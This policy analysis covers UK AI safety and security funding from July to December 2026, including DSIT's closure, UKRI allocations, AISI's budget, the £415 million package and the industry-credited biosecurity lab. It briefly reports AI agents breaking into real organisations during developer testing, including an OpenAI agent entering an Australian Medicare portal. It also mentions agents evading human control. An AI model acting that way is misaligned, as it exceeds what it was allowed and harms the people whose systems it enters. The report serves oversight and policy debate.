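The result depends heavily on how the two labs are classified. Someone who accepted the government's original description of their research, as a way to make AI more transparent and trustworthy, could count all £60 million and get about 60%. A tenth is closer to what the labs have said they will do. But they have not yet published detailed research plans, and a serious programme on reliability at either lab would raise the figure considerably.

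## July to December 2026: the science department is closed and the AI security budget grows

In July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, closed DSIT and divided its work among three departments. Since then, UKRI and AISI have answered to different ministers for the first time. Three months after the closure, the government announced a large rise in spending on AI security, with no stated role for UKRI.

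### Who took over DSIT's work

The government set out the division in its fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*.

| Department | Main work it took from DSIT |
|---|---|
| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST) | Science and innovation |
| Cabinet Office | AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector, AISI |
| Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) | Telecoms, online safety, the Government Digital Service |

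DBIST is the old Department for Business and Trade with a new name and a wider remit. Burnham also created an AI Taskforce close to his office, with a prime ministerial adviser on AI, to lead the government's overall strategy. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attends cabinet. The government published his main autumn speech under both the Cabinet Office and DBIST, so he probably works across both departments.

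The fact sheet does not list a new department for the AI Research Resource or for DSIT's £11 million assurance fund. Either could reasonably go to DBIST, because researchers and companies would use the money, or to the Cabinet Office, because both are part of AI strategy.

### UKRI's new sponsor and its AI budget

UKRI is not in the fact sheet either, but its sponsor is evidently DBIST. On 21 October DBIST's science minister, Chris McDonald, and one of its directors general, Alexandra Jones, answered questions about UKRI's budget from the Commons science committee. Jones told MPs that the reorganisation had changed neither the research budget nor the method of allocating UKRI's money, according to Salmon (2026), in *Where will the £1bn for world-leading clusters come from?*

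Closing DSIT therefore did not change UKRI's four-year allocations, including the £1,584 million for AI. It is less clear who now directs the part UKRI was going to spend on DSIT's behalf. In February the government called this work "subject to change" in a press release that UKPOL reproduced. DBIST most likely inherited it with the rest of the research budget, but the Cabinet Office now sets AI strategy, and its officials may expect to choose the research subjects. If DBIST wanted commercial products and the Cabinet Office wanted security testing, UKRI could receive two sets of priorities for the same money.

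Two other decisions threaten the AI allocations more than the reorganisation does. Burnham promised £1 billion through UKRI for "world-leading clusters", places where related companies and universities are close together. McDonald said the money would come from changing priorities within UKRI, but not from curiosity-driven research. Jones implied that officials were looking at the other two research buckets, strategic priorities and innovative companies, which contain both of UKRI's AI budget lines.

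The £1 billion is about 6% of those two buckets. If the AI lines contributed in proportion, their share would be about £100 million. That might not mean a cut, because UKRI could count an AI grant to a team in a recognised cluster towards the total. It would still affect where the money went, so a good safety group at a university outside any cluster could lose out.

The other pressure comes from defence spending. In June the previous government's Defence Investment Plan cut every department's capital budget by 1% over four years. The Budget of 28 October cut those budgets by a further 1% in each of the three years from 2027-28 (Coe, 2026, *The Budget*). Research counts as capital spending in government accounts, so the cuts apply to the budgets that fund UKRI.

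DSIT's capital budget for 2026-27 was £15.2 billion, and 2% of that is about £300 million a year. If UKRI's AI lines took an equal share, they would lose around £27 million over the three years, slightly less than either of the new university laboratories expects to receive. Ministers could instead protect AI and cut other research more deeply. A week before the Budget, Jones told MPs that officials were still working out the contributions to defence.

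### The case for closing DSIT, and the objections

The government argued that every industry and public service depends on technology, so it is not a separate sector. DBIST is meant to support ideas from basic research through to growing companies, with closer links to the state's investment bodies. McDonald told the committee that this would address Britain's long-standing difficulty in applying and commercialising its research. According to Salmon (2026), in *Chris McDonald sets out the government's innovation priorities*, he had made a similar case to university leaders in September, stressing the need to keep the benefits of research in Britain.

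This is a good argument for research that leads to a product. A company with a new tool for testing AI might need a research grant, then an investor, then help with exports, and it could now find all three through one department. The argument is weaker for much of AI safety research, where success often means that something bad doesn't happen and there is nothing to sell. A department whose main job is industrial growth may not give such research much weight. But DSIT had also put growth first since 2025, so the difference may be small.

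The case for moving AISI is harder to judge. The government justified the Cabinet Office's wider role mainly by the urgent need to spread AI through the civil service. AISI is now closer to the prime minister, which should help it warn ministers quickly. But it also sits in the department responsible for persuading civil servants to use AI, and its tests may give those civil servants reasons not to. AISI had much the same problem inside DSIT.

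In the Royal Society's *Changes to government science department*, its president, Paul Nurse, said science must be "in no way a junior partner" in the new department and regretted the departure of Lord Vallance as science minister, but he did not oppose the merger outright. MPs were more worried about the transition, and in August a parliamentary committee asked the government to clarify what the closure meant in practice, according to Times Higher Education's *'Vital issues' being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026). Their concern was reasonable, since Jones did not give her assurance about UKRI's budget until three months after the closure.

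In Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to 'fundamental policy redesign'* (2026), a former ministerial adviser thought Burnham might want a "fresh start" on science funding. This has not happened so far. UKRI still has its buckets and allocations, although the cluster money could change how it uses them.

The technology industry does not seem to have campaigned against the closure. In October, its leaders warned that Britain could become dangerously dependent on foreign AI companies without a comprehensive strategy for its own (Koopman, 2026, *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants*). This objection to policy would apply whichever department was in charge.

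The closure of the science department also makes it harder for UKRI and AISI to fund AI safety research jointly. When they ran the Systemic Safety Grants together, one secretary of state was responsible for both and could settle a disagreement. A new joint scheme would need two departments to agree on its subject and budget. This is possible, as UKRI already runs programmes for other departments, but the need for agreement gives AISI another reason to run its grants alone.

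### A year of security incidents

The new departments took over during a bad year for AI security. According to the *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos model found critical software flaws that experts and automated tools had missed for more than two decades. AISI tested the model. Such a system can help defenders repair flaws or help attackers exploit them first.

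AI models also broke into real organisations, including government bodies, while their developers were testing them. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) links several of these cases to the British measures that followed. In one case, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare portal, and nobody disclosed the breach for months.

The Trump administration blocked AISI and other testing bodies outside the United States from examining the newest American models. By 12 October AISI had resumed testing, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after working with the developers and the American government. AISI is vulnerable because its access to a model depends on the company's goodwill and, as the block showed, on the American government's permission.

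### The AI minister's speech of 12 October

Narayan set out the government's response at Imperial College London in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He compared the present with the Industrial Revolution, when, he said, Parliament passed laws to protect children in factories but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, which had only four inspectors at first. He concluded that new laws need institutions with the expertise to act on them.

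He presented AISI as one of these institutions. The comparison is a little awkward, because AISI, unlike the factory inspectors, has no law to enforce.

The speech and the press release, Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), contained four main commitments:

- Ministers would use frontier AI to look for weaknesses in government computer systems. Two pilots had already helped to find and fix more than 1,000.
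- AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and DCMS would work out how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents.
- The government would consider new legal duties on AI risks, including the reporting of near misses.
- Britain would support work on AI verification, which checks whether developers' claims about how they built and tested a system are true.

Narayan also said that AISI would take a significant role in technical standards and that AI would be a central subject of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He told companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. This was advice, since no British law gives ministers a general power to stop a release.

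Verification is the commitment closest to UKRI's work because it overlaps heavily with assurance, which TAS, RAi UK and York's doctoral centre have all studied. UKRI would be a natural body to fund the research. The government promised further details in the coming months. Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, asked whether the pledges went far enough. This was difficult to tell on 12 October because the pledges had very little money attached.

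### The £415 million package

On 24 October, four days before the Budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) listed four security items totalling £415 million.

| Item | Sum (£ million) | Purpose | Who will probably spend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | 100 | Use AI to detect biological threats and develop treatments | A new independent non-profit |
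| Other biosecurity work | 65 | Surveillance of diseases, vaccines and treatments for priority pathogens | Health, animal health and defence agencies |
| AISI | 120 | Test AI systems, study their risks, develop technical standards | AISI, in the Cabinet Office |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | Use AI agents to improve cyber defences | Not stated, probably the NCSC or DCMS |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | Find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy | Not stated, probably the NCSC |

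The table splits the £165 million biosecurity item in two. The Cyber Shield money includes a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and cybersecurity firms. It will also pay for early work on a regulatory "sandbox", which lets companies try new products under a regulator's supervision.

On Budget day the chancellor, John Healey, added £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI agents operating outside their intended controls, and £24 million for cybersecurity in hospitals, schools and other public services. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) put the whole AI package at more than £700 million, but this includes support for British technology firms, such as another £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund. The Budget repeated the four items from 24 October, so adding the two announcements together would count them twice.

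Most of the £415 million will pay for using AI against other threats. The Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre will use AI to protect computers, and the new lab will begin with early detection of disease and faster development of medicines. This work differs from studying why an AI system might deceive its users or escape their control, though its aims are worthwhile and AI has made some of the threats worse. Only AISI's £120 million, or 29% of the total, is mainly for research on AI systems themselves. Adding the agentic security unit to both figures raises the share to 35%.

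The £120 million is still a large sum for this field, more than the budgets of TAS, RAi UK and BRAID put together.

### How many years, and how much is new?

The Treasury did not say what period any of the four items covered when it announced them. It announced a smaller item, for studying how AI will change jobs, as £10 million "per year", so the security sums are probably totals over several years.

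The period matters most for AISI, which previously expected £60 million a year until 2029-30. The possibilities for the extra £120 million include:

| Period for the extra money | Extra per year (£ million) | AISI's annual budget (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 60 | 120 |
| Three years, 2027-28 to 2029-30 | 40 | 100 |
| Four years, 2026-27 to 2029-30 | 30 | 90 |

Three years seems most likely because it matches the rest of the current spending plans, but the Treasury could have chosen another period. The next Spending Review, in 2027, could also change the funding for later years. If all the money arrives by March 2030, AISI's four-year total rises from £240 million to £360 million. UKRI would then need to spend about 23% of its AI budget lines on safety and security to match AISI, up from 15% before the announcement.

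The AISI money is the most likely to be new. The Treasury called it "additional", and the DSIT plans for 2026-30 had included only enough to maintain AISI's existing operations. The AI Biosecurity Lab is a new organisation, but its £100 million may not be new money, since a department can pay for a new body by closing an old programme.

It is harder to tell whether the £65 million for other biosecurity work is new money. The government had already pledged money from the 2025 Spending Review for a network of national biosecurity centres, according to its *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report*. Some of the agencies in the new initiative work in the same area. The sums could be entirely separate, or the October figure could include some earlier commitments.

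HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) says the government has fully funded all of the Budget's policies. This means only that the chancellor's overall sums add up, and a department may still have to cut an existing programme to pay for a new one. Because the same Budget cut capital spending, a department could gain money for AI security and lose money for other research on the same day.

### Credits from OpenAI and Anthropic

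The government said the AI Biosecurity Lab had backing of up to £300 million, but only £100 million of that is public money. OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing the rest, which *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) describes as credits and model access "rather than cash".

The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) outlines the terms. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company that applies AI to biology, will collaborate on research, but the Cabinet Office did not give a monetary value for their contributions.

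A credit lets the lab use a company's models up to a stated value. The lab can't use it to pay a biologist's salary or buy laboratory equipment. The companies probably value the credits at their normal prices, which may be well above what it costs them to run the models. If running a model cost half its listed price, £100 million of credits would cost the company £50 million. The lab also gets the full value only if it uses all the credits. The credits could be very useful to a lab that needs a lot of AI, but adding £200 million of them to £100 million of cash gives a misleading total.

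The arrangement creates a possible conflict of interest, because the lab will study biological risks "including those enabled by advances in AI". If its scientists found that an OpenAI or Anthropic model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, publishing the result or giving it to a regulator could embarrass a company that supplies much of the lab's computing. Even without any threat from the company, staff who hoped to renew the credits might be slower to start that kind of study.

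Ministers are now considering new legal duties for AI risks while accepting a large contribution from two of the firms those duties could affect. This creates a difficulty for the government similar to the one the Alignment Project already raised for AISI.

The arrangement also has advantages. Biosecurity researchers need the most capable models, and developers may restrict the features most useful for biology because those are also the most dangerous. A lab without special access might fall behind the people it is trying to stop. The first projects, on early detection and treatments, do not require the lab to judge its donors' products. Because two rival companies contribute, the lab could continue some of its work if one withdrew. The public money should also cover its basic costs.

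The credits seem worth accepting, provided that the lab either leaves the testing of its donors' models to AISI or has firm rules for doing that testing itself. The Cabinet Office promised a scientific advisory committee, with details to follow, but its announcement did not describe any rules on conflicts of interest. The most useful protection would be a fixed term for the credits that the companies could not shorten in response to the lab's findings. Publishing the agreements would let outsiders check the terms.

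### Does any of the money pass through UKRI?

The Treasury gave UKRI no role in any of the four security items. The lab's £100 million will go to an independent non-profit, and the health, animal health and defence agencies are not part of UKRI. AISI has its own grant staff and did not need UKRI for its last two schemes.

The £25 million challenge fund is the most likely exception, because Innovate UK regularly runs competitions for small companies on behalf of other departments. But the government could instead use Sovereign AI, which is running its own competition, described in the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. That competition covers cybersecurity as well as health, and includes work with the NCSC on testing the security of AI agents.

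University researchers may still benefit. The AI Biosecurity Lab plans to work with academic institutions, and AISI could spend part of its £120 million on grants. In August, before it had the extra money, AISI said that another programme like the Alignment Project was unlikely in 2026. The Treasury did not say how much of the increase was for outside research, and AISI could use all of it for staff, computing and testing.

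Speed is a sensible reason for leaving UKRI out of the most urgent work. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026). Many results from new UKRI grants would arrive too late, whereas an agency that already monitors networks can start sooner.

That reason does not apply to slower problems, such as verifying a developer's claims or explaining why a model ignores its instructions. These need years of research, often by people outside government. The October package increased AISI's budget by half but made no matching commitment to the universities that train many of its future staff.

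The money bypasses UKRI's research councils, so the Haldane duty does not cover it. Ministers could therefore create and fund a biosecurity lab without asking experts to compare it with rival proposals. Once the lab is running, it should have more freedom from ministers than AISI because it is an independent non-profit, but it will still depend on the government for cash and on two companies for much of its AI.

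### Plans for legislation

The government has chosen to work mainly through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. In October it considered three additions: better protection from AI agents that evade human control, reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and a way to review serious incidents.

Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and Muncaster reported that the bill would be amended. But the official press release committed the government only to "explore" strengthening parts of the bill and the wider rules, and to work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the organisations that would have to comply.

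A reporting duty would be useful and could supply cases for the kind of investigation system that Carl Macrae proposed in his Systemic Safety Grants project, but someone has to notice an incident before they can report it. Carla Baker of the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks cited the Medicare case and argued that organisations must monitor their agents' actions as they happen. She also said the law's success would depend on which organisations it covered and how it defined "frontier" and "incident". Richard Wainwright of Okta, another security company, wanted the government to consider "kill switches" for AI agents. Both companies sell security products and could gain from stricter rules, but Baker's point about definitions is strong.

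Defining terms such as "near miss" is partly a research problem. A regulator would need to know, for example, whether an agent that tried and failed to open a forbidden file had caused one. Companies might send in thousands of trivial reports if the rule covered every failed attempt, but the regulator would miss the warnings those attempts can give if it covered only successful break-ins. Technical teams could study which behaviours tend to precede serious failures, and lawyers could turn the results into a workable rule. UKRI's explainable AI call might support some of the technical work but would exclude a project that was mainly legal.

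At the Budget, the government promised to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches and how to deal with insecure technology. No general AI bill seems to have followed by early December, and AISI still had no basis in law.

A law could require companies to give AISI access to models they sell in Britain, which would make AISI less dependent on their goodwill. But the law could not override American restrictions on sharing a model with foreign testers. If the American government blocked access again, British ministers could forbid the sale of an untested model in Britain, but they would have to decide whether the country could do without it.
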